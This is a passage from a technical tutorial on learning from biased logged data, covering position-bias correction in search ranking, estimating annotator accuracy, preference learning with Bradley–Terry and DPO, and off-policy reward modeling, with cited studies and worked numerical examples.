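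Hager and colleagues prove that such overlap can replace swaps. Take two sets of rank effects and relevance scores that predict the same clicks, and let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between their effects for rank $k$. If a document with features $x_1$ appears at rank $k$ and one with features $x_2$ appears at rank $k'$, then

$$|\Delta_k - \Delta_{k'}| \le 2L\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert ,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the relevance score can change as the features change. If the features are nearly the same, the two solutions must nearly agree on the difference between the two ranks. With $L = 5$ and features 0.01 apart, they can disagree by at most 0.1. The errors can add up along a chain of ranks, so nine such links could leave an error of 0.9 between ranks 1 and 10.

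In a test on a million simulated search sessions based on documents from Bing, a model with a separate relevance value for each document could not recover the true rank effects from a fixed ranking. When the model computed relevance from document features instead, it recovered them almost perfectly, even though no documents had swapped positions.

The theorem assumes that relevance depends only on the features and varies smoothly with them. Adding features makes the first assumption more plausible but close matches between documents rarer. A deep network can fit more complicated preferences, but its scores may differ sharply between nearly identical documents.

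### Did good rankers produce worse training data?

Several researchers noticed that two-part models learned less from clicks on a good ranker's results than from clicks on a poor one's. This was worrying because companies try to build good rankers.

*Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to confounding. A good ranker puts relevant documents at the top, so rank becomes a strong clue to relevance. The rank network can then easily account for clicks that are due to relevance, because its input is a single number. If the old ranker were perfect, the rank network could learn all the relevance information and leave the relevance network useless. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the related argument that strong rankers cause models to overestimate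 how often users look at the top ranks.

Zhang and colleagues proposed two remedies. Dropout randomly switches off the rank network's output during training, so the relevance network has to account for more of the clicks. Gradient reversal gives the rank network a second task, predicting relevance, and trains it to do that task badly.

The test used simulated clicks on documents that experts had graded for relevance. The old ranker sorted documents by a mixture of the expert grade and random noise. The table shows how closely each trained model's ranking matched the experts' grades, measured by nDCG, where 1 is the best possible order.

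| Weight of expert grade in old ranking | No position correction | Two-part model | With gradient reversal | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.386 | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.406 |
| 0.2 | 0.388 | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.422 |
| 0.6 | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.433 | 0.413 |
| 0.8 | 0.398 | 0.294 | 0.422 | 0.409 |
| 1 (sorted by grade) | 0.419 | 0.333 | 0.416 | 0.412 |

The ordinary two-part model did better than no correction only when the old ranking was random. Both remedies prevented the decline, but with a perfect old ranker, no correction did slightly better than either remedy.

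Hager and colleagues observed the same decline but found the explanation unsatisfactory. A correlation between rank and relevance does not by itself cause bias if the model includes both, just as question type caused no bias at the help desk when the log recorded it.

They reached a different conclusion by looking at what training does. Let $\mu(d,k \mid q)$ be the probability that the old ranker shows document $d$ at rank $k$, and let $\varepsilon(q,d,k)$ be the true click probability minus the model's prediction. Training stops improving the effect of rank $k$ when

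$$\sum_q P(q)\sum_d \mu(d,k \mid q)\,\varepsilon(q,d,k) = 0 ,$$

and there is a matching condition for each document. If the model can predict every click probability correctly, all the errors are zero and the conditions hold whatever the old ranker did. So if the click model is right and the log can separate rank from relevance, the old ranker adds no bias, however good it was.

If the model is wrong, the errors have to balance out instead, and the old ranker determines how much each error counts. Suppose rank has no effect on clicks, and each page shows an official website, which users click 50% of the time, and a copy of it, which they click 20% of the time. The developer's features don't distinguish the two, but the old ranker could, and it put the official site first except in sessions where it used a random order.

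| Sessions in random order | Clicks at rank 1 | Clicks at rank 2 | Estimated rank effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | −1.39 |
| Half | 42.5% | 27.5% | −0.67 |
| All | 35% | 35% | 0 |

In the middle row, the prediction for rank 1 is 7.5 points too low for official sites, which appear there 75% of the time, and 22.5 points too high for copies, which appear there 25% of the time. Weighted by those frequencies, the errors cancel, so training stops at the wrong answer. The mistake also affects other documents. With the rank effect from the first row, a different kind of document that users click 20% of the time at rank 2 would look as relevant as one they click 50% of the time at rank 1.

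This is the problem of hidden information again, and Hager and colleagues found that the earlier simulations had created it by accident. The old rankers in those simulations sorted documents directly by expert grades, which the documents' features can't fully predict, so the rankings used information about relevance that the new model could never learn. When Hager and colleagues replaced these rankers with a neural network trained to predict the grades from the features, the decline became much smaller.

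In their own simulations, they made the model wrong in three ways. They fitted a linear model to non-linear preferences, gave the new model only 100 of the old ranker's 136 features, and sorted by expert grades. In each case, the estimated rank effects were somewhat wrong even with fully random rankings, and got worse as the rankings became less random. An old ranker that put the worst documents first distorted the estimates just as strongly, so the cause is uneven placement combined with a wrong model, not the old ranker's quality. The damage to the final rankings was less consistent.

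Even so, Zhang and colleagues had identified a real danger. Their theoretical argument restates the identification problem: when rank and relevance are correlated, many combinations of rank effect and relevance can fit the clicks equally well, and training may settle on a bad one. It is also realistic that the old ranker used information the new model lacks, since companies lose features and forget to document business rules.

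### Reweighting the displays

The best fix is a better click model. If that isn't possible, Hager and colleagues suggest weighting each display by $1/\mu(d,k \mid q)$ to mimic a log in which every document appeared equally often at every rank.

In the half-random example, official sites appear at rank 1 in 750 of 1,000 sessions and get a weight of 1.33 there. Copies appear there in the other 250 sessions and get a weight of 4. Each group then counts as 1,000 displays, so the weighted click rate at rank 1 is 35%. The same calculation for rank 2 also gives 35%, so the estimated rank effect is zero, which is correct. With no random sessions, every weight is 1 and weighting changes nothing, because the log contains no copies at rank 1 to count more heavily.

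The simulations showed the same pattern. Reweighting didn't help when the ranking was fixed, but at every other level of randomness it produced the same rank effects as a fully random ranking would have. Those effects were still slightly wrong, because reweighting removes only the old ranker's contribution to the bias.

However, Hager and colleagues calculated the probabilities by counting how often each document appeared at each rank for each query. Real logs rarely repeat query-document pairs often enough for that. In a cleaned sample of search data from the Chinese company Baidu, 11.7 million query-document pairs appeared about 14.5 million times, or 1.2 times each on average. A developer would have to estimate the probabilities from features instead, and hidden information could make those estimates wrong too.

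### Baidu's log and its expert judges

Most of this research relies on simulated clicks. The main exception is Baidu-ULTR, which contains over 1.2 billion real search sessions from April 2022 and a separate set of about 397,000 query–document pairs that experts graded. Its creators reported that correcting for position brought hardly any improvement.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found faults in that first comparison: random order scored higher than every model, and one correction used preset position effects instead of estimating them from the data. They removed placeholder documents, which made up over 20% of the data, and repeated the comparison with better text representations and carefully tuned models.

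The table gives each model's DCG score, which adds up the experts' grades for its top ten results and gives less weight to lower ranks. Random order scores 6.69.

| How the model learns from clicks | No position correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| One document at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
| The whole list at once | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Pairs of documents (LambdaRank) | 8.23 | 8.22 |

Changing the way the model learned from clicks raised the score by up to 0.7, while the best correction added about 0.1. BM25, a decades-old formula based on the words that a query and document share, scored 9.54 without any tuning. None of the models came close to that, even though some of the click-trained ones had BM25 scores among their inputs.

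When Hager and colleagues used corrections to train language models from scratch, the effects were larger but not always beneficial. The two-part model raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46 for models that learned from one document at a time. For models that learned from whole lists, two corrections lowered the score from 8.48 to 7.45 and 7.80.

Yet position bias was clearly present. Four methods gave similar estimates of it, and every corrected model that outputs click probabilities predicted held-out clicks better than the uncorrected model. Hager and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that the log can be used to separate the effects of rank and relevance. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because three of the methods rely on the same movements of documents between ranks. The researchers acknowledge that Baidu probably moved documents for reasons missing from the log, and that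 could bias all three estimates in the same way.

Other explanations are possible. The models trained on documents from the top ten results, but the experts graded documents from the top thousand, many of which were probably much less relevant. Experts and users may also want different things. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) points out that real pages mix text with videos, images and advertisements of different heights, so corrections based only on rank may not fit how people behave.

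de Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, tested whether confounding was to blame. They first reconstructed Baidu's old ranker by training a model to predict the logged order, which it did with a score of 0.933 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.705 for random order. They then compared several models on the experts' grades.

| Model | Score on expert grades |
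|---|---|
| Random order | 0.317 |
| Reconstructed old ranker | 0.353 |
| Clicks, no correction | 0.366 |
| Clicks, two-part model | 0.375 |
| Clicks, two-part model with dropout | 0.369 |
| Clicks, two-part model with Luo and colleagues' adjustment | 0.366 |
| Trained on expert grades | 0.539 |

The remedies for confounding did slightly worse than the ordinary two-part model, which also was not especially weak on queries that the old ranker handled well. De Haan and Hager conclude that this log shows no evidence of confounding. But the theory concerns strong rankers, and the reconstructed ranker was only slightly better than random by the experts' standards, so the test was a weak one. They also didn't test gradient reversal.

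### A live test with users

Users responded more favourably than Baidu's experts did. Zhang and colleagues ran a four-week experiment on the home page of the Chrome Web Store, where Google offers extensions for its browser. They compared two alternatives with the two-part model the store was already using.

| Model | Click rate | Users who clicked at all |
|---|---|---|
| No position correction | +1.21% | −5.78% |
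| Two-part model with gradient reversal | +2.90% | +0.96% |

Removing the correction produced slightly more clicks but from noticeably fewer people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected model favoured extensions that were already popular, which suited some users but lost others. Gradient reversal improved both measures, which supports using it in practice but doesn't show that their explanation of the problem is right, because weakening the rank network would also help if hidden information had exaggerated the rank effects.

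Tests on logged clicks had suggested that the correction was harmful. On the following month's clicks, the uncorrected model scored 0.505 and the ordinary two-part model 0.495. Perhaps this was because those clicks had the same position bias, which favored a model that reproduced the old order. Adjusting the score for position narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. A company that relied on these scores would have dropped the correction and lost almost 6% of the users who clicked.

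## Labels and preferences from unknown annotators

The tests on Baidu's log treated experts' grades as the truth. Many datasets have only labels from people or models that make mistakes. A developer may not know how accurate each annotator was, who labelled which items and why, or how the items or pairs shown to annotators were chosen. If several annotators labelled the same items, the developer can estimate each one's accuracy from their pattern of agreement, but only under assumptions about how they made mistakes and how they came to label those items.

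### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records that contain errors when nobody knows the true answers. In their model, each item has one true label, and each annotator $m$ has a *confusion matrix* of the probabilities $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ of giving label $j$ when the truth is $k$. Given the true label, annotators make mistakes independently of each other.

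If we knew the true labels, we could estimate the error rates by counting. If we knew the error rates, we could calculate how likely each label was to be true. We know neither, so the method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes them out. Let $z_{im}$ be annotator $m$'s label for item $i$, and $c_k$ the share of items whose true label is $k$. The first step estimates the true labels:

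$$p(y_i = k) \;\propto\; c_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k).$$

The second step re-estimates the error rates, counting each item in proportion to those probabilities:

$$\theta_m(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j} p(y_i=k)}{\sum_i p(y_i=k)} .$$

It also updates $c_k$ to the average of $p(y_i=k)$.

Suppose annotators A, B and C judge whether help-desk replies solved the customer's problem, and their accuracy is currently estimated at 90%, 80% and 70%. Half of all replies succeed. For one reply, A says it succeeded, and B and C say it failed. The first step gives success a score of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 and failure a score of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056, so the probability of success is 49%. The second step re-estimates each annotator's accuracy, counting this reply as 0.49 of a correct answer for A and 0.51 each for B and C. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

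### Three annotators and two annotators

The procedure always returns an answer, but other answers may fit the labels equally well. For three annotators, we can check this by hand if each is equally accurate on successes and failures. Two annotators with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$g_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 2g_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

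Suppose A and B agree on 74% of replies, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If $p$ is an annotator's accuracy and $s = 2p-1$, then $s_A s_B = 0.48$, $s_A s_C = 0.32$ and $s_B s_C = 0.24$. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $s_A^2 = 0.64$, so $s_A = 0.8$ and A is 90% accurate, which makes B 80% accurate and C 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so we also have to assume that the annotators do better than chance.

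*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) builds an estimator on correlations within triplets of annotators and proves that no other method has a better worst-case error. The estimator's accuracy depends partly on the three most informative annotators. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) also uses triplets, and adds a confidence interval for each person. An earlier technique assessed each person by merging everyone else into two "super-workers", each giving its group's majority answer. This fails when people label different items, because a super-worker's error rate then changes from item to item.

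The agreement rate between two annotators is not enough to establish how accurate each one is. A rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%, or 100% and 74%. Developers face this problem when they use one model to check a public dataset. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined five open collections of preference pairs, each pair containing a chosen and a rejected reply. In four of the five, an independent scoring model favoured the chosen reply in only 70–80% of pairs. If agreement is 75%, the recorded choices could be 75% accurate and the scoring model perfect, or both could be about 85% accurate. Djuhera and colleagues used the scores, along with ratings of the prompts, to select a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. This filtering also replaced some of the unknown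 annotators' preferences with the scoring model's.

If annotators can be better at recognising successes than failures, each annotator has two error rates. With two annotators there are then five unknowns, the four error rates and the share of true successes, but the labels provide only three independent frequencies. Three annotators provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is enough if all three are informative. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that two annotators also suffice if the items fall into two groups with different shares of true successes.

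Suppose annotator A marks 66% of replies to easy questions and 34% of replies to hard ones as successful, while annotator B marks 62% and 38%. The gap is 32 points for A and 24 for B, so A's labels track true success more closely, in the ratio 4 to 3. Replies that both annotators mark as successful make up 51% of the easy group and 23% of the hard group. If both annotators are better than chance, only one solution fits all six figures: A is 90% accurate, B is 80% accurate, and the true success rates are 70% for easy questions and 30% for hard ones. This solution requires each annotator to have the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful if replies to hard questions are also harder to judge.

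### Shared mistakes

The formula above relies heavily on the assumption that annotators err independently. Suppose three language models act as judges, and a shared blind spot makes all of them wrong on 20% of items. On the rest, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so each has an overall accuracy of 70%. Any two of them agree on 82.5% of items, which gives an estimated accuracy of 90% under the formula. If both labels are equally common and the blind spot affects them equally, a model that assumes independent errors fits the frequency of every combination of answers exactly, so collecting more labels from the same judges can't reveal the mistake.

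Such blind spots are likely. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language-model judges share training data and model families, so their errors need not be independent. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the average of their votes is about as precise as that of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are about as precise as two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this loss on real panels and found that established ways of combining votes could not make up for it.

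An analyst who doesn't assume that judges' errors are independent can only put bounds on their accuracy. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) lists every set of accuracies that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, whether or not their errors are correlated. If two judges disagree on 26% of yes-or-no items, one of them is wrong each time, so they can't both be more than 87% accurate. Both could be much less accurate and still give the same answers.

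Annotators' errors also coincide when some items are harder than others, even if the annotators share no blind spot. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and every annotator is 95% accurate on the easy ones and 55% accurate on the hard ones. Their true average accuracy is 75%, but two annotators agree on 70.5% of items, and the formula estimates their accuracy from this as 82%.

The damage is worse if the hard items went to particular annotators. Say an expert is 95% accurate on easy items and 75% on hard ones, while a novice is 90% accurate on easy items and 60% on hard ones. If the expert labelled mostly hard items and the novice mostly easy ones, the expert would have the higher overall error rate. The model would then use the novice's label when the two disagreed about a hard item.

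An extension called GLAD gives each annotator an ability $\alpha_m$ and each item an easiness $\beta_i$, and sets the probability of a correct label to $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i})$. This is more realistic, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether labels can determine the parameters of such models. If the log shows why each item went to each annotator, the analyst can estimate error rates separately for each kind of item.

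### Labels without names

Without annotator identities, an analyst can't calculate how often two particular annotators agree, only how the labels on each item are split. For preferences, there may also be no single true label. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when each annotator must choose one of two replies, anonymous labels reveal only the average preference. An even split between two replies is consistent with at least three explanations.

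| Explanation | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People who would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a weak, changeable preference | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps hold firm and opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie, but the form forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer would want to treat these cases differently, by averaging out the noise, adapting replies to each user, or asking a better question. Uneven splits are ambiguous too. If 70% of labels favour one reply, up to 60% of the answers could be hidden ties, split evenly between the two replies.

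Asking the same person twice separates firm camps from noise. Code the answers as +1 and −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people in their average answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{two people disagree}) - \Pr(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \tfrac{\tau}{2} .$$

Letting people abstain reveals ties. A developer needs both kinds of data to measure both. In simulations built from the proofs, using anonymous labels to choose the right response to disagreement worked about as well as guessing, and only the two kinds of data together reliably identified all three cases.

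Each question has its own values of these quantities, and estimating $\tau$ with a margin of error of 0.1 can take about 400 repeat pairs per question. A developer could collect that many only for a small sample of questions. The people asked must also answer afresh, because anyone who remembers and repeats an earlier answer will seem to have a firm view.

### Groups that disagree

Developers train a *reward model* on preference pairs to predict how good a reply is. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry rule, under which people prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$ with probability $\sigma(u(a)-u(b))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $u$ gives each reply a single score, regardless of who is judging.

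*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what happens when annotators have different preferences. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from students, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point of value from the information and 20% gain 10. The average student gains 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out.

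Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. Borda count reflects how many people prefer a reply but gives too little weight to how strongly they prefer it. Annotators, like voters, can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The Borda ranking still matches the ranking by average value if the hidden differences between people affect every reply in the same random way, but no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

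Some of this disagreement can be detected without identities. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of one, then calculate the share of the variation in scores that the replies themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean score}) + \text{average variance within a reply}} .$$

They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. When they hid which instruction applied, $r^2$ was 0.53, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone.

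This is consistent with the result about anonymous labels. The model compares many replies on a common scale and assumes a shape for the spread of scores, so it can detect that the labels are more inconsistent than one scale allows, but it can't distinguish lasting disagreement from noise. The figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. A version of the model that assumed a different shape gave 0.53 for the harmlessness labels alone, the same value that indicated mixed instructions in the first version.

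The range of scores is still useful. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead scored each reply by the low end of its range, which lowers the scores of replies on which the two instructions conflict. The rate fell to 13% for one version of their model and 20% for the other. Both versions were about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness.

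### Which pairs the annotators saw

The Borda result assumes that every pair is equally common. In practice, an earlier model usually wrote the replies, so the pairs over-represent what that model tended to write, which affects what is learned from them even if every label is right.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with chosen reply $w$ and rejected reply $l$, it minimises

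$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. In effect, DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reply's score and fits the Bradley–Terry rule to it. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, October 2025) shows that the mix of preference pairs can reverse what DPO learns. Its example has three replies with true scores of 3 (best), 2 (good) and 1 (poor). The model has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and gives the good, best and poor replies probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore make the good reply more likely only by making the best one less likely. The table shows the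 result of training with $\beta = 1$ and unlimited, correctly generated labels.

| Pairs in the data | Best reply | Good reply | Poor reply | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| All three pairs equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Only good against poor | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |

In the last row, annotators correctly label the good reply as better than the poor one. Fitting those labels raises $\theta$, which makes the best reply the least likely.

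Less extreme data can also cause the reversal. If the other two pairs are equally common, it happens once comparisons between the good and poor replies make up more than about 65% of the total. An old model would produce such a mix if it wrote the best reply less than about 12% of the time and the good and poor ones equally often.

If the model could set each reply's probability freely, the mix would not matter. The two-part click models failed in the same way, because they couldn't fit everything and their data were unevenly distributed. Real language models have billions of parameters but far more possible replies, so Gopalan and colleagues argue that these models have the same weakness. A toy example can't show how severe the weakness is in practice.

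The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds a temporary adjustment to each reply's score during training to account for what the model can't represent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO on a general preference dataset and 39.3% after AuxDPO on the same data. This is good evidence for the method, but the experiment didn't vary the mix of preference pairs, so it can't show that the mix caused DPO's lower score.

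A good reply may also be missing from the pairs. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO then has no direct signal to make that reply more likely. According to their theorem, the reply's probability does not change, but this can't be true of models whose parameters affect many replies at once. In the last row of the table, the best reply's probability fell from 33% to 9% even though the reply did not appear in any pair.

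They also derive the policy that DPO would reach if it could fit the data perfectly and the chosen and rejected replies were independent:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected replies. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected replies come from the starting model, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so the model simply learns to imitate the chosen replies. In their experiments, better chosen replies consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Someone with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on finding or writing better replies to choose from.

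Collecting new pairs from the current model is another way to improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that any method limited to old pairs can need a number of pairs proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ measures how poorly the model that wrote the replies covers those the ideal policy would give. If the model retrains in rounds and people label its latest replies each time, the number is proportional to $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because each round's model writes more informative pairs than the last. For an error of 0.01, the factors multiplying $C$ are 10,000 and about 5. The proof covers a simplified class of models and assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, so it may not hold when annotators disagree with each other.

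### Reward models trained on an earlier model's replies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes longer than DPO but allows a more direct correction. A starting model writes pairs of replies, people pick the better reply in each pair, and a reward model learns from their choices. The developer then trains the language model to write replies with high predicted rewards. As the language model changes, it writes replies unlike those in the pairs, and the reward model becomes unreliable. Predicted rewards keep rising while actual quality stalls or falls.

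Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old pairs with importance weights. If $\pi_1$ is the starting model and $\pi_i$ the current one, each pair gets the weight

$$\frac{\pi_i(w \mid x)\,\pi_i(l \mid x)}{\pi_1(w \mid x)\,\pi_1(l \mid x)} .$$

The annotators' choice probabilities cancel out of the weights, since the same people would judge the same pair the same way. Retraining the reward model requires no new labels or replies. The correction is useful because a reward model of limited size can't be accurate everywhere, and the weights focus its training on the kind of reply the current model writes.

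The researchers tested this on summarisation with Pythia 1B, a small open language model. A larger reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results in place of human annotators. They retrained the small reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also reset parts of the training algorithm and changed the *KL penalty*, which normally keeps the model close to its starting point, to keep it close to its latest version instead. The table shows how often the larger reward model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

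| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 59.6% |
| With resets only | 60.0% |
| With the moved penalty only | 67.5% |
| Full correction, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full correction, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points, so most of the gain did not require a corrected reward model. These results come from single runs. In a separate comparison over three runs, however, the full method averaged 73.6% and the standard one 62.9%. The full method also did better with larger models and on a chatbot task, where it gained only about three percentage points.

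The weights themselves may have contributed little. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Powers up to 0.03 gave similar or slightly lower win rates, with no clear trend. The main comparison has no run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, so retraining alone might have produced the remaining gain.

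To calculate the weights, a developer needs the probability of each reply in every pair under both the starting model and the current one. Ackermann and colleagues name this requirement as the method's limitation. It rules out pairs from an unknown model unless someone can estimate that model's probabilities. When the weights depend this weakly on the probabilities, a bad estimate would do little harm, since even a millionfold error would change a weight by only 1.4%.

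Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) avoids the need for the old model's probabilities by weighting DPO's pairs only by how likely the current model is to write them. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is a true correction only if the old model was equally likely to write any reply. They consider WPO a reasonable choice when the old model is unavailable. It beat DPO in only three of six comparisons in their results, although they describe it as a consistent improvement.

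## Training a new policy on an old policy's output

Preference training needs pairs of replies, but many logs contain only single replies, each with a result. The simplest way to train a new policy on such a log is to have it imitate the replies that worked. A developer can do this without knowing anything about the old policy, including the probabilities it assigned to its replies. However, the new policy keeps most of the old one's preferences.

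### What imitating successes aims at

*Reward-weighted imitation* gives each logged reply a weight $u(x,a)$, which is never negative and is larger for better results. With unlimited data, it trains the new policy to maximise

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\,u(x,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid x).$$

The developer doesn't need to know $\mu$, which enters only through how often each reply occurs in the log. The new policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. This means that the ratio $\mu(a \mid x)\,u(x,a)/\pi(a \mid x)$ is the same for every reply, which gives

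$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{\mu(a \mid x)\,u(x,a)}{\sum_b \mu(b \mid x)\,u(x,b)} .$$

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) state the same result for language models in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*. The target is the old policy multiplied by the weight, and this target can be far from the best policy.

Suppose an old model gave reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, and A succeeded in 50% of cases and B in 75%. Successful A replies make up 40% of the log and successful B replies 15%. A model that imitates only the successes will give B in 15/55 = 27% of cases. Its success rate is 57%, compared with 55% for the old model and 75% for a model that always gives B. On the help desk, where "always long" would raise the success rate from 60% to 65%, imitating successes raises it to only 60.3%.

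Steeper weights don't help in this example. Exponential weights, $e^{r/\eta}$, are a common choice, and a smaller $\eta$ favours successes more strongly. But all successes have the same result, so these weights can at most exclude the failures, which gives 27% again. Dividing each weight by the old policy's probability would remove the old preference and raise B to 60%, but that probability is missing.

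The new model can do better when the text of a reply determines whether it succeeds. For example, A and B might be two methods of solving a math problem, each of which the old model sometimes carried out correctly. A new model that learned to write only the correct solutions would always solve that problem, though it would still use method A 73% of the time.

### When the caution helps

Staying close to the old policy is useful when the log is a poor guide to what works, as it can be when a reply has few records. Suppose reply A really succeeds 50% of the time and reply B only 25%, but the log has just ten records, in which four of the eight A replies and both B replies succeeded. A developer who switched entirely to B would lower the success rate from 45% to 25%. Imitating the six successes would lower it only to 42%.

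Imitation can also do less harm when information is hidden. On the help desk without question labels, switching to short replies would lose five points, whereas imitating the 350 short and 250 long replies that succeeded loses less than one. In theory, imitation also gives no probability to replies that the old policy never tried, so it avoids the errors that importance weighting makes about them.

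This caution holds for the formula, which assumes unlimited data. If the log has four replies to a question and only one succeeded, the training target for that question is that one reply. Sakhi and colleagues warn that weighted imitation can quickly concentrate on a few high-scoring replies, especially with steep weights. The model's output then loses variety, which researchers call *entropy collapse*.

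### Training against failures

A developer can weaken the old preference by also training against failures. The usual way is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from each result, so that a success has weight $1-b$ and a failure has weight $-b$. The table shows the effect in the original example, where A succeeds 50% of the time and B 75%.

| Baseline | Old share of A × average weight | Old share of B × average weight | Share of B in the target |
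|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 27% |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 47% |
| 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.55 | −0.04 | 0.04 | No maximum |

So a moderate baseline helps. The trouble starts in the last row, where the baseline equals the old model's average success rate. The objective is then

$$0.04\log\pi(B) - 0.04\log\pi(A),$$

which grows without limit as the probability of A approaches zero. For a policy with one adjustable score per reply, every training step pushes the scores apart by the same amount, however rare A has already become.

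The same baseline is standard when a model trains on its own fresh replies, but it does much less harm there. As A becomes rarer, it appears less often in the new data, so the push against it weakens. In a fixed log, the old failures stay in the data no matter how rarely the model would now produce them, so training keeps pushing against them. This can make other replies worse, because all of a language model's replies depend on the same parameters.

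The unlimited push may also fail to lead to the best reply. Suppose the old model gave three replies 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, with success rates of 40%, 60% and 80%. The average success rate is 52%. Multiplying each reply's share by its success rate minus that average gives −0.06, 0.032 and 0.028. The second reply's score rises fastest because the old model gave the third, which is the best, too rarely. The new model therefore ends up always giving the second reply.

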